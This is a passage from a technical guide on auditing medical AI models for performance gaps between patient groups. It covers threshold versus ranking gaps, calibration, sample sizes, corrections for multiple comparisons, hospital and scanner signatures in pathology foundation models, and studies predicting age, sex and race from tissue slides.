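Error rates can differ between two groups because the model separates positives from negatives less well in one of them, which is a ranking gap. They can also differ because one group's scores are all a little higher, so a shared threshold falls at a different point in that group's score distribution. This is a threshold gap, and comparing the groups' AUROCs does not reveal it, because AUROC reflects only ranking.

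In this invented example, scores within each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone with a score above 1 gets the positive label.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of negatives | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average score of positives | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity at threshold 1 | 84% | 93% | 69% |
| False positive rate at threshold 1 | 16% | 31% | 16% |

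AUROC depends here on the distance between the average positive score and the average negative score. In group A, a random positive score minus a random negative score averages 2, with a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(2 / √2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In group B, all the scores are 0.5 higher, so the distance and the AUROC stay the same. But at the shared threshold, the model finds more of the true cases in group B than in group A and raises nearly twice as many false alarms.

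Neither group A nor group B is clearly better off, since A has more missed cases and B has more false alarms. A threshold of 1.5 for group B would give it the same 84% sensitivity and 16% false positive rate as group A, although separate thresholds for patient groups have problems of their own. Group C needs a better model, because a different threshold wouldn't be enough. Lowering its threshold to 0.5 would raise sensitivity to 84%, but the false positive rate would rise to 31%.

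Error rates alone can suggest whether a gap is a threshold gap or a ranking gap. If the group with higher sensitivity also has more false positives, that suggests a threshold gap. If one group has lower sensitivity but the false positive rates are equal, as in the invented lung audit with sensitivities of 90% and 80%, that suggests a ranking gap. Equal AUROCs don't fully rule out a ranking gap, because two groups can have the same AUROC while one has higher sensitivity at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. It therefore helps to compare sensitivities at the false positive rate the hospital intends to use.

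### What a score means in each group

If doctors see the score itself, it should also be well calibrated. Among patients with a score of 0.3 for an IDH1 mutation, about 30% should have the mutation, and this should hold in every group:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, A = a) = s

A threshold gap can come from poor calibration. In the example above, suppose half of the patients in each group are positive. A patient with a score of 1 then has a 50% chance of being positive in group A but a 27% chance in group B. The scores aren't probabilities, but no single way of converting them into probabilities could be right for both groups.

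Good calibration does not guarantee equal error rates, however. If a mutation is more common in one group, well-calibrated scores will tend to be higher there, and a shared threshold will tend to produce more true positives and more false positives. Equal error rates can also leave positive labels less reliable in one group. Suppose a model has 84% sensitivity and a 16% false positive rate in two groups, and the mutation is present in 15% of one group and 40% of the other. A positive label is correct 48% of the time in the first group and 78% in the second. When mutation rates differ, no model that produces false positives can have equal sensitivity, equal false positive rates and positive labels that are equally likely to be correct. The auditor has to choose which of these to equalize, and will face this choice in practice for EGFR prediction in Asian and White patients.

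The simplest calibration check compares the average score in each group with the share of that group's patients who have the mutation. A finer check sorts patients into bands by score and makes the comparison within each band, but with 40 patients and ten bands, each band would have only about four patients.

### Evidence from chest X-rays

Pathology lacks a large experiment that separates ranking gaps from threshold gaps, so the best evidence comes from a chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues. They built one model for each pairing of nine public encoders with 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung, which made 117 models. Each model had one threshold, set so that it caught 80% of positive images in a validation set. Two of the X-ray collections include patients' race: MIMIC-CXR from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and CheXpert from Stanford Hospital. Each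 supplied around 10,000 test patients.

| Race gap, best group against worst | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Typical AUROC gap, in points (expected by chance) | 6.0 (4.6) | 3.4 (3.3) |
| Models with a significant sensitivity gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant false positive gap | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Typical false positive gap, in points (expected by chance) | 11.8 (3.8) | 5.9 (2.9) |

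The typical model at the Boston hospital produced 12 more false positives per 100 healthy images in the worst group than in the best. The direction of the errors also suggests a threshold gap. The same group had the fewest false positives and the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 Boston models, about twice the 29 expected if the two were unrelated. At Stanford, this happened in 48 models against an expected 39, which is much weaker evidence.

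Among Boston patients under 40, for example, the typical false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients, and typical sensitivity was 50% and 70%. If the scores follow bell curves like those in the worked example, each group's rates imply an AUROC of about 0.78 or 0.79. So the models seem to have ranked patients about equally well within each group, but at the shared threshold they missed a much larger share of findings in Hispanic patients.

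The pattern held in another 299 models, including 13 built on a network with random, untrained weights. None had a significant race gap in AUROC at either hospital, but 259 had a significant false positive gap in Boston and 140 had one at Stanford. For age, however, adjusting thresholds would not be enough, because 64 of the original 117 models had a significant AUROC gap between age bands within hospitals.

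These results don't rule out ranking gaps between race groups. A measured AUROC gap typically had to reach 8.2 points in Boston and 6.5 at Stanford to be statistically significant. Even a true gap of that size would go undetected about half the time, because the measured gap falls below the true one about as often as above it. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that future studies test for equivalence instead. In such a test, the researcher sets a tolerable gap in advance, say 3 points, and must show that the data exclude anything larger.

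It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to pathology. When Lotfinia and colleagues retested published studies, Vaidya's pathology study provided sensitivities but no usable AUROCs. In the other fields, only 1 of 34 AUROC gaps between patient groups was significant, and none was under a more cautious version of the test. Across all fields, including pathology, 36 of the 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate were significant. These results fit the X-ray finding, but they don't show whether the gaps for lobular cancer, lung adenocarcinoma and IDH1-mutant glioma are ranking gaps or threshold gaps.

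Vaidya's data could give a first answer. If the group with the lowest sensitivity for lobular cancer also had the highest for ductal cancer, that would suggest a threshold gap. If it had the lowest for both, a ranking gap would be more likely. The retest reports the size of each gap but not which group had the lowest sensitivity.

### The gap that chance alone produces

The gap expected by chance between the best and worst groups depends on both the number of groups and their size. The table shows the average gap, estimated with a normal approximation, when true sensitivity is 90% in every group.

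| True cases in each group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups | 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 points | 7 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 100 | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| 400 | 2 points | 3 points | 3 points | 5 points |

An audit that compares two sexes and ten age bands will therefore tend to find a larger gap for age, even if the true gap is no larger. Lum and colleagues show that the same upward error affects the other common summaries of group differences, such as the largest deviation from the average.

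They suggest reporting the variance between groups and subtracting the part that chance contributes:

corrected variance = Σₖ (Yₖ − Ȳ)² / (K − 1) − Σₖ σₖ² / K

Here Yₖ is the measured sensitivity in group k, Ȳ is the average of these sensitivities, K is the number of groups, and σₖ² is the sampling variance, Yₖ(1 − Yₖ) / nₖ for nₖ true cases. Suppose sensitivity is 90% in a group with 400 true cases, 80% in one with 40 and 92% in one with 50. The standard deviation between groups is 6.4 points before the correction and 4.7 points after it. If the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

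The bootstrap, the usual way to get a margin of error, is inaccurate here without correction. It draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the gap many times. But the test set already contains chance differences between groups, and each draw adds more. In simulations of 100 groups with equal performance, none of the 95% intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value. A second correction, for the noise added by the bootstrap, raised the share of intervals containing the true value to over 99%.

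Lotfinia and colleagues avoid this problem in their test of the best-minus-worst gap by looking only at how far each group moves between draws:

1. Measure sensitivity (or another measure) in each group of the full test set, and take the highest minus the lowest.
2. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, with replacement, and include all the images of each patient drawn.
3. In this draw, subtract from each group's sensitivity its value in the full test set. The highest of these changes minus the lowest is a gap due to chance.
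4. Repeat 1,000 times. The p-value then follows from the same formula as in the retest of Vaidya's study, with 1,000 draws instead of 2,000.

For example, suppose two groups have sensitivities of 90% and 80%, an observed gap of 10 points. If a draw gives 88% and 83%, the sensitivities have changed by −2 and +3 points, so the gap due to chance is 5 points.

Drawing whole patients in step 2 is essential when patients have several images. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled race among patients, a test that treated each image as independent still flagged 52% of the false positive gaps as significant, while a test that drew whole patients flagged the expected 5%. The error may be smaller for slides, but patients in the CPTAC lung cohort have 3.1 slides on average. Zhang and colleagues combined each patient's slides into one prediction, which also solves the problem.

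### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% in 40 patients from the smaller group and 90% in 400 from the larger. The gap is 10 points, and its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.065, or 6.5 points.

The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 6.5, or about −3 to 23 percentage points. The data are consistent with a model that is slightly better for the smaller group, but also with one whose miss rate is about 23 points higher in that group. Newcombe's method, which is more reliable in small groups, gives about 0 to 25 points, so the limits are approximate.

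If the true gap is 10 points, an audit of this size has only about a one in three chance of finding it significant. To reach the customary 80% chance (80% power), the standard error has to fall to 10 / (1.96 + 0.84) = 3.6 points, which requires about 150 patients in the smaller group. Adding patients to the larger group hardly helps, because the smaller group would still need about 125 even if the larger one were unlimited. Detecting a gap of 5 points, with sensitivities of 85% and 90%, requires about 680 patients in each group.

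These are numbers of true cases in the class, not of all patients. Lobular tumours make up 10 to 15% of breast cancers, so finding 150 lobular cases takes 1,000 to 1,500 breast cancer patients from the smaller group. TCGA is nowhere near that. *Characteristics of The Cancer Genome Atlas cases* gives these counts for patients with a recorded race:

| TCGA cancer type | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
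| Breast | 758 | 183 | 61 |
| Colon | 215 | 59 | 11 |
| Head and neck | 454 | 48 | 11 |
| Cervix | 221 | 30 | 20 |
| Bladder | 327 | 23 | 44 |
| Liver | 189 | 17 | 161 |
| Oesophagus | 114 | 5 | 46 |
| **All cancer types** | **4,845** | **500** | **554** |

Breast is the only cancer type in TCGA with at least 150 Black patients. It has 183, of whom perhaps 18 to 27 have lobular tumours. For most cancers, an audit on TCGA alone can detect only very large gaps between Black and White patients. With 40 cases in the smaller group, the gap would have to be about 21 points for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

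Holding back only part of a cohort for testing makes this worse. Each of Zhang and colleagues' TCGA test sets had 89 patients, which works out at about 64 White patients, 16 with no reported race and 9 "Others". If a model were right for 90% of patients in all three groups, the average gap in accuracy would still be roughly 12 points. The researchers repeated the random split 20 times and ran 500 evaluations for each, but all 10,000 evaluations drew on the same 98 "Others". Averaging the gaps from many splits doesn't remove the part due to chance, because each of those gaps is already too large. Averaging each group's accuracy over the splits before taking the difference helps, but the margin of error still has to reflect the number of patients.

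An auditor with too few patients can pool several hospitals, but a gap may then appear in the pooled data that isn't found within any single hospital. In Lotfinia and colleagues' X-ray data, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC when the test combined all hospitals, but none had one within either hospital that recorded race.

### Correcting for many comparisons

With four attributes, two measures and three tasks, an audit makes 24 comparisons, enough for about one false alarm at the usual 5% level. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with 0.05 × i / m. The largest p-value that is below its limit counts as significant, as do all smaller ones.

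For example, five comparisons might have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.024, 0.041 and 0.20. Their limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three are significant. With a Bonferroni correction only the first would be significant, and with no correction the first four would be.

The result depends on which comparisons the auditor corrects together. Lotfinia and colleagues treated each combination of attribute and measure as a separate family, so running many tests for age could not affect the results for race. The Mount Sinai researchers made a similar choice in their study of whether slides reveal age, sex and race. There is no single right way to group the comparisons, but the auditor has to fix the families before seeing the p-values. Otherwise, it's easy to move an unwelcome result into a larger family, where it may no longer be significant.

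Correction also raises the number of patients needed. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons, the smaller group in the example above would need about 360 true cases instead of 150. It therefore makes sense for auditors to name two or three main comparisons in advance, such as sensitivity for lung adenocarcinoma in Black and White patients, and recruit enough patients for those. They can still report the other comparisons with their intervals, as results to check in a later audit.

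## Separating differences between hospitals from differences between patients

A model can perform equally well for Black and White patients within each hospital and still show a racial gap when an auditor pools the hospitals' results. Hospitals stain and scan slides differently, see different mixes of cases and serve different populations. If a model does worse on one hospital's slides, and Black patients are more likely to go there, the pooled figures will be worse for Black patients.

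This invented example gives the sensitivity for lung adenocarcinoma at two hospitals:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Both hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 304 / 320 = 95% | 60 / 80 = 75% | 364 / 400 = 91% |
| Black patients | 19 / 20 = 95% | 60 / 80 = 75% | 79 / 100 = 79% |
| **Gap** | **0 points** | **0 points** | **12 points** |

The pooled gap has a standard error of 4.3 points, so an ordinary significance test would flag it, and more patients would only make it look firmer. When sensitivity is the same for both groups within each hospital, the pooled gap is the product of two differences:

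pooled gap = (share of Black patients at hospital 2 − share of White patients at hospital 2) × (sensitivity at hospital 1 − sensitivity at hospital 2)

Here that is (0.8 − 0.2) × 20 = 12 points.

The gap does harm Black patients, since the model misses 21% of their cancers and 9% of those in White patients. But the problem arises at hospital 2 and has to be fixed there, perhaps by changing a scanner setting or the threshold. Training on more slides from Black patients at hospital 1 wouldn't help. An auditor who looked only at the pooled gap would also overlook the 80 White patients at hospital 2, who fare just as badly as the Black patients there.

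Pooling hospitals can also hide a gap. Suppose sensitivity is 85% for Black patients and 95% for White patients at hospital 1, and 65% and 75% at hospital 2. If 80% of Black patients go to hospital 1 and 80% of White patients go to hospital 2, pooled sensitivity is 81% for Black patients and 79% for White patients, even though it is 10 points lower for Black patients at each hospital.

The mix of diagnoses often varies by hospital too. If most of hospital 2's training slides show squamous tumours, the model can learn the shortcut that slides which look like hospital 2's are probably squamous. It will then miss adenocarcinomas there, and the errors will fall most heavily on the patient group most likely to use that hospital.

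### Site signatures in TCGA

In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) looked for links between patient characteristics and hospitals in six TCGA cancer types. In breast cancer, age, ancestry, hormone-receptor status and three-year outcomes all differed significantly between the contributing hospitals. The images also differed between hospitals. Fixation, stain recipe, time in the stain, scanner and image compression can each affect an image's appearance, and these effects together form a site signature.

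A network that Howard's team trained to identify which hospital a slide came from averaged an AUROC of 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer type. A network given only the patients' clinical details averaged 0.623, so most of the hospital signature seems to be technical. Standardising the colours did not remove it, as AUROC stayed above 0.85 with every method. Using slides from a single hospital, the team also raised the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 slides by up to 5%. A network could then pick those slides out of 69 with an AUROC of 1.00, or 0.934 in grayscale.

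To find out how much models rely on the signature, the team trained them using two kinds of cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, slides from one hospital can be in both the training and the test data. In the site-preserved version, a hospital's slides are either all in the training data or all in the test data. Across 58 traits, AUROC was 0.069 lower on average in the site-preserved version. Of the 56 traits that models could predict in the ordinary version, they could no longer predict 20 in the site-preserved version.

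| Trait predicted from the slide | Ordinary AUROC | Site-preserved AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, lung squamous cell carcinoma | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| ALK gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |

When hospitals were kept out of training, ancestry prediction fell to chance for breast cancer and lung squamous cancer. Most of the apparent performance had come from recognising hospitals. That doesn't prove the tissue contains no information about ancestry, because keeping a hospital out of training also removes its patients, and some hospitals supplied many of the patients with African ancestry. Performance barely fell for distinguishing ductal from lobular breast cancer, or for predicting several common mutations, such as TP53 in lung adenocarcinoma. Results for rare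 traits such as ALK fusions are harder to interpret because their AUROC varies a good deal by chance.

Howard's team also looked at the University of Chicago, the only hospital in the breast collection where most patients had African ancestry. Models trained with ordinary cross-validation misclassified tiles from its European-ancestry patients as African-ancestry more often than models trained with site-preserved cross-validation did. This fits the explanation that models use the hospital as a shortcut to ancestry, but the test used 2,206 tiles from only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

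Models can learn a hospital's signature without being trained to recognise hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* (Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues, 2023) compared two encoders with the same architecture, using 8,579 TCGA slides from 141 sites, 57 of which had supplied only one type of cancer. Features from DenseNet, trained only on everyday photographs, identified the hospital with 70% accuracy among the 24 largest contributors. Features from KimiaNet, trained to classify cancer types on TCGA slides, reached 86%. KimiaNet also identified hospitals more accurately within each cancer type, so the mix of cancers at each hospital can't fully explain its advantage.

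The signature also distorted image search, in which software finds the slides most similar to a given one. For ten prostate slides from the University of Pittsburgh, 43 of the 50 closest matches also came from Pittsburgh, where about 10 were expected.

### Foundation models encode the hospital too

A foundation model may still be sensitive to a hospital's stain, even though it learns from far more slides than these older networks. Self-supervised training rewards an encoder for capturing whatever distinguishes one image from another, including the stain and the scanner.

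de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a measure of the balance between biology and hospital. For every tile, they found the 50 tiles with the most similar features and counted two kinds of match:

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same hospital

Both counts are totals over all tiles, and a neighbour with the same cancer type and hospital adds to both. If tiles have on average 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same hospital, the index is 0.75. On 2,000 TCGA tiles covering five cancer types and five hospitals, Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only one of the ten foundation models above 1. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier correctly identified the hospital from the features for 93 to 99% of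 tiles, but the cancer type for only 69 to 83%.

The hospital also helped cause errors. When a tile's nearest neighbours led to the wrong cancer type, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours for Phikon-v2 came from the tile's own hospital, compared with the fifth expected by chance.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) presents a larger benchmark, PathoROB, and reports robustness deficits in all 20 foundation models tested. The data cover 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to an announcement by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study. The hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model classified a malignant tile as normal with high confidence because the tile came from a hospital that the model associated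 with healthy tissue. The best-performing models were larger ones with more varied training data and ones that learn from images and text together.

PathoROB's index ignores neighbours that match in both diagnosis and hospital, or in neither. It gives the share of the remaining neighbours that have the same diagnosis but come from another hospital. It therefore runs from 0 to 1, and an auditor can't compare a PathoROB score with Virchow2's 1.2 on de Jong's index. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports a higher index for every encoder after fine-tuning, so some encoders may have improved since these scores were measured.

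Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out a weakness in this index. On PathoROB's tumour-detection tiles, fewer than half of the tiles had any informative neighbours, and for UNI it was fewer than one in ten. Their alternative gives every tile a score:

margin = (b − a) / (b + a)

Here a is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from other hospitals, and b is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. A negative margin means that a tile is closer to the same-hospital tiles than to the same-diagnosis tiles. The margin was negative for 13% of tiles with Virchow2, 22% with Virchow, 22% with CONCH, 47% with Prov-GigaPath and 65% with UNI. It was negative for 35% with an encoder trained on everyday photographs, so pathology pretraining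 does not always reduce the hospital's influence. Pathology pretraining did make UNI better at recognising tumour, with a balanced accuracy of 98% against 92% for the photograph encoder.

### Reversing the link between hospital and diagnosis

Encoding the hospital does no harm if the aggregator doesn't use that information. To test whether it does, Lin and colleagues at Xiamen University (not the Harvard team that ran the 20-cancer audit) built training sets in which each hospital supplied only one class. In the test set, each hospital supplied only the other class. A model that relied entirely on the hospital would get every test slide wrong, while the swap would not affect a model that relied on the tissue. The team also ran a milder test, in which the training data had no artificial link between hospital and class and the test slides came from new hospitals.

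The table gives accuracy on TCGA slides, with the result for an ordinary mixed split before each arrow.

| Encoder | Lung subtyping, new hospitals | Lung subtyping, link reversed | IDH1 prediction, new hospitals | IDH1 prediction, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 95% → 93% | 94% → 80% | 92% → 76% | 91% → 29% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 94% → 92% | 94% → 80% | 92% → 87% | 92% → 35% |
| Virchow | 93% → 90% | 92% → 77% | 90% → 59% | 89% → 19% |
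| CONCH | 93% → 92% | 93% → 90% | not reported | not reported |

Predictions usually depended on the tissue in lung subtyping but on the hospital in IDH1 prediction, where the visible signs are subtler and accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. Real data rarely link hospital and label this strongly, and Lin and colleagues regard the test on new hospitals as closer to clinical use. UNI's accuracy in IDH1 prediction still fell by 16 points on that test. If one racial group were 30 percentage points more likely than another to attend the unfamiliar hospitals, a drop of that size would produce a pooled accuracy gap of about 5 points, even with no racial difference within any hospital.

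CONCH held up much better than the others in lung subtyping. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its training on captions, which direct it towards what pathologists describe. They support this explanation by comparing two small encoders with the same architecture and training images. The one trained without labels identified the hospital for 79% of lung tiles, compared with 68% for the one trained on cancer-type labels. A robustness score alone is not enough to choose an encoder. Virchow had about as few hospital-dominated tiles as CONCH in Grisi's comparison, but its performance fell as much as UNI's when the link was reversed.

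Of the three race gaps in Vaidya's study, the gap in IDH1 prediction is the most likely to be affected by differences between hospitals, because its test patients came from TCGA's many hospitals rather than from a single hospital group. There are also too few of these patients to break the gap down usefully by hospital.

### Scanners and harder tasks

Different hospitals can use the same scanner model, and one hospital can use several scanner models. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (Akebli and Della Mea, 2026) therefore tested ten foundation models with mixed data, on a hospital absent from training, and on a scanner absent from training.

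The change lowered AUROC by at most one point for telling colorectal tumour from benign tissue. Accuracy in sorting breast tissue into four classes fell more, by 4 to 9 points at new hospitals and by 6 to 11 points on new scanners. Most of this loss came from confusing non-invasive with invasive tumour, a distinction that affects staging and treatment. With Phikon-v2, the share of non-invasive tiles labelled invasive rose from 4% to 24% at new hospitals and 30% on new scanners. With Virchow2, it rose from 3% to 8% at new hospitals and 14% on new scanners.

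AUROC in the breast task fell by only 2 to 4 points. A new scanner seems to shift the scores more than it changes their ranking, so a difference between hospitals may look like a gap between racial groups when performance is measured at a fixed threshold.

### How to run the check

1. **Record the hospital and scanner for every patient.** In TCGA, the two characters after "TCGA-" in the sample code identify the contributing site, but each code covers one hospital and one cancer type. A hospital can therefore have several codes, and sometimes several spellings of its name, which the auditor has to merge.
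2. **Count patients by hospital, diagnosis and race.** This table shows how strongly the three are linked, and whether any hospital has enough patients from both groups for a comparison.
3. **Assign whole hospitals to folds.** A fold is one of k parts of the data, each of which serves once as the test set. Random assignment can leave a fold with hardly any cases of one class, so Howard and colleagues choose the assignment that minimises

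   error = Σ over f and c of [ Σₛ m(s, c) × n(s, f) − N(f) / k ]²

n(s, f) is the number of patients of class f at hospital s, N(f) is the total for that class, and m(s, c) is 1 if hospital s is in fold c and 0 otherwise. With 60 squamous cases and three folds, the target is 20 per fold, and a split of 26, 20 and 14 adds 36 + 0 + 36 = 72 to the error. For a race audit, it makes sense to define each class by both diagnosis and race.
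4. **Train on all folds but one and test on the one left out.** After k rounds, every patient has a prediction from a model that never trained on their hospital's slides. The threshold should also come from the training hospitals.
5. **Measure the gap within each hospital, then average.** The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way to combine such comparisons, weights each hospital by W × B / (W + B), where W and B are its numbers of White and Black patients with the disease.
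6. **Repeat the comparison on a test set from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training collection.**

Step 3 doesn't always work well. In Howard's study, 32 of the 58 traits split perfectly and seven split badly. All seven were in colorectal cancer, for which fewer hospitals had contributed data. The split also applies only to the aggregator, so an encoder pretrained on TCGA, such as CTransPath, has still been trained on slides from the test hospitals.

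In the invented example, the weights in step 5 are 18.8 for hospital 1 and 40 for hospital 2. The average gap is zero, with a standard error of 4.9, so the 95% interval runs from about −10 to 10 points. The comparison removes the hospital effect but can't rule out a racial gap of several points.

The checks answer different questions, and a model can pass one and fail another:

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
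|---|---|---|
| Site-preserved splits | A good result that depends on recognising hospitals from training | Worse performance at some new hospitals, which can still produce a pooled racial gap |
| Comparison within hospitals | Differences between hospitals in staining, scanning and case mix | Differences between groups inside a hospital, for example in stage, specimen type or scanner |
| Outside test set | Reliance on traits shared by the whole training collection | Hospital effects within the outside set, if it pools several hospitals |

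For a claim about race, the comparison within hospitals matters most. The race gaps in AUROC in Lotfinia's X-ray data disappeared in this comparison. A site-preserved split on its own would not have removed the 12-point gap in the invented example, because the model could do worse at hospital 2 even if it had never trained on slides from there.

### When one hospital supplies most of a group

If every Black patient came from hospital 2 and every White patient from hospital 1, the 20-point gap between Black and White patients could be due to the hospitals, the patients or any mixture of the two. No statistical adjustment could separate these explanations, and both hospitals would have a Mantel–Haenszel weight of zero.

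Less extreme cases are nearly as bad. The University of Chicago had 17 patients with African ancestry and three with European ancestry, which gives a weight of 2.55. Even if all 20 had the disease and true sensitivity was 90% in both groups, the margin of error on the sensitivity gap would be about ±37 percentage points.

Site-preserved splits cause another problem when one hospital supplies most of the patients from a minority group. If that hospital is in the test fold, the model trains on few patients from the group and may do worse on them for that reason alone. The audit would then show a gap that the finished model, trained on all the hospitals, might not have. If the hospital is always in the training data, too few of these patients remain for testing. Howard and colleagues also warn that a site-preserved split can hide a true link between tissue and outcome when that link occurs at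 only one hospital.

The best solution is to collect more patients who break the pattern, such as White patients from hospital 2. Adding 20 of them to the 80 Black patients there raises hospital 2's weight from zero to 16, and adding 80 raises it to 40. Rescanning existing slides is cheaper. One centre in Akebli and Della Mea's colorectal data scanned the same slides on two machines, and an auditor could similarly scan hospital 2's slides on hospital 1's scanner. If sensitivity rises from 75% to 85%, the scanner accounts for about half of the 20-point difference. The rest could come from staining, case mix or the patients themselves. Staining fresh sections from both hospitals in one laboratory would test the effect of staining, if the tissue blocks still exist.

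## Whether models use signs of age, sex and race in the tissue

Suppose a gap between Black and White patients persists within every hospital. One possible cause is that the model picks up signs of race in the tissue and lets them influence the diagnosis. Kun-Hsing Yu gives this as the reason for the gaps in the Harvard audit. Testing it means keeping three claims apart:

- **Readable**: a network trained for the purpose can predict a patient's race, sex or age from the slide.
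- **Encoded**: the features inside a diagnostic model contain this information, although nobody trained the model to find it.
- **Used**: the model's diagnosis depends on the information.

A model can encode a patient's race without using it to make a diagnosis, and encoding alone would not explain a performance gap. The final layer of a diagnostic model multiplies each number in the slide's numerical description by a weight. If the numbers that reveal race get weights near zero, race has almost no effect on the diagnosis, even though a second network could predict race from the same description.

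### What a network can read from routine slides

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, published in November 2026 by Shengjia Chen, Gabriele Campanella and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, measures how well models can predict demographic attributes from 1.3 million H&E slides, which come from 257,322 patients and 25 organs. The team used a small pathology foundation model to turn the tiles into features, then trained attention-based aggregators for each organ to predict sex, one of six age groups, or one of five race categories. They left out sex prediction for six organs, including the prostate and breast, which leaves 69 combinations of organ and attribute.

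For each category, the team calculated the AUROC for telling its patients from everyone else, and then averaged over the categories.

| Tissue | Sex | Age group | Self-reported race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Stomach | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Breast | not tested | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Lung | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Brain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| **Average of all organs tested** | **0.83** | **0.73** | **0.66** |

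Race was easiest to predict from skin tissue and hardest from pancreas tissue, where the AUROC was 0.53. The average AUROC was 0.75 for Black patients, 0.72 for White patients, 0.62 for Hispanic patients and 0.54 for "Other". An AUROC of 0.66 is far too low to identify one patient's race reliably, but a weak signal can still shift a model's scores across thousands of patients.

These networks could have relied on something other than the patient's biology. For instance, fibroadenomas, which are benign breast lumps, are more common in younger women, so a network that recognises them can predict age from the diagnosis. The team therefore tried three controls.

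They first balanced the groups, by resampling so that each category appeared equally often in training. Next, they used a language model to extract the diagnosis from each pathology report, sorted similar diagnoses into clusters, and calculated AUROC only within clusters:

AUROC within diagnoses = Σₖ (nₖ / N) Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the AUROC in cluster k, nₖ is the number of cases in that cluster, and N is the total number of cases. If a network had learned only to associate fibroadenomas with young patients, that association would not raise its AUROC within the fibroadenoma cluster.

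For the last control, the team changed how it trained the network, using small groups of cases with similar diagnoses, one case from each demographic category. Diagnosis was therefore of little help in telling the cases in a group apart. For comparison, the team trained a second network on groups assembled without regard to diagnosis.

| Control | Compared with | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
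| Balanced categories | Ordinary training | −0.006 | −0.007 | −0.018 |
| AUROC within similar diagnoses | AUROC over all cases | −0.010 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Training groups with similar diagnoses | Training groups with any diagnosis | −0.005 | −0.017 | −0.013 |

All the average reductions are small. In the last control, AUROC for sex was 0.828 after ordinary training, 0.702 after training on groups of any diagnosis, and 0.697 after training on groups with similar diagnoses. Grouped training therefore accounts for nearly all of the fall, possibly partly because the network saw fewer cases. For stomach tissue, each round of grouped training covered at most 2,048 cases for sex prediction, compared with about 17,000 in ordinary training.

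When the comparison was limited to similar diagnoses, prediction scores changed more than average in some organs. The score for predicting race from skin fell from 0.79 to 0.76. The score for predicting sex from lymph nodes fell from 0.96 to 0.93, probably because many of the women's nodes came from breast cancer operations.

The Mount Sinai team caution that clusters of diagnosis text can't capture all differences in disease, clinical history or how patients were chosen for biopsy. Breast tissue had only ten clusters, one of them for invasive carcinoma, so tumours of different grades and stages were probably grouped together. The data come from a single health system, and the study did not locate the visual features behind the predictions or test whether any diagnostic model relies on demographic information. The age results have a further weakness because the team split the data by case,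 so a patient with two biopsies could be in both the training and the validation data.

### Skin, and the trouble with haemorrhoids

An earlier study from the same group, *Predicting Patient Self-reported Race From Skin Histological Images with Deep Learning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the choice of cases can matter. It started with 5,266 slides from 2,471 patients. One laboratory had stained and scanned them all, which removes much of the site signature. AUROC for race averaged 0.702 across four encoders.

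AUROC was highest for Asian patients, at 0.795. But 61% of their cases were haemorrhoids, largely because about half of the Asian patients had been treated at one site with an unusual mix of cases. When the researchers balanced the haemorrhoid cases and removed several other conditions, AUROC for Asian patients fell to 0.724. When they kept only inflammatory skin disease, skin cancers and benign growths, it fell to 0.570. Under the same restriction, AUROC was 0.799 for White patients and 0.762 for Black patients, about where it had started. Overall AUROC fell only from 0.702 to 0.663, so an auditor who checked only that figure would have missed how much the result for Asian patients depended on haemorrhoids.

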